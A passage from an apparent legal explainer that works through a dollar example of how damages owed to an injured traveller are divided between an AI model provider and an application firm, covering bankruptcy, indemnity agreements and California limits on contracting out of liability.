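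The traveller could therefore collect $118,000 from the provider: the full $100,000 and 30 per cent of the $60,000. The provider's final share is $48,000, so it could claim $70,000 back from the application firm. If the application firm is bankrupt, the provider bears that $70,000, and the traveller loses the $42,000 that the application firm owed her for pain and suffering. This gives a provider some reason to check that its customers can pay for the harm they cause.

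The two firms can agree in advance to divide liability differently. The application firm might promise to cover all claims against the provider, which would make it responsible for the provider's $48,000 as well. A provider with that promise has less reason to repair its model, unless it doubts that the application firm could pay. California law does not let a firm use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or deliberate harm, but the application firm could still have to pay for the provider's careless failure to update its model.
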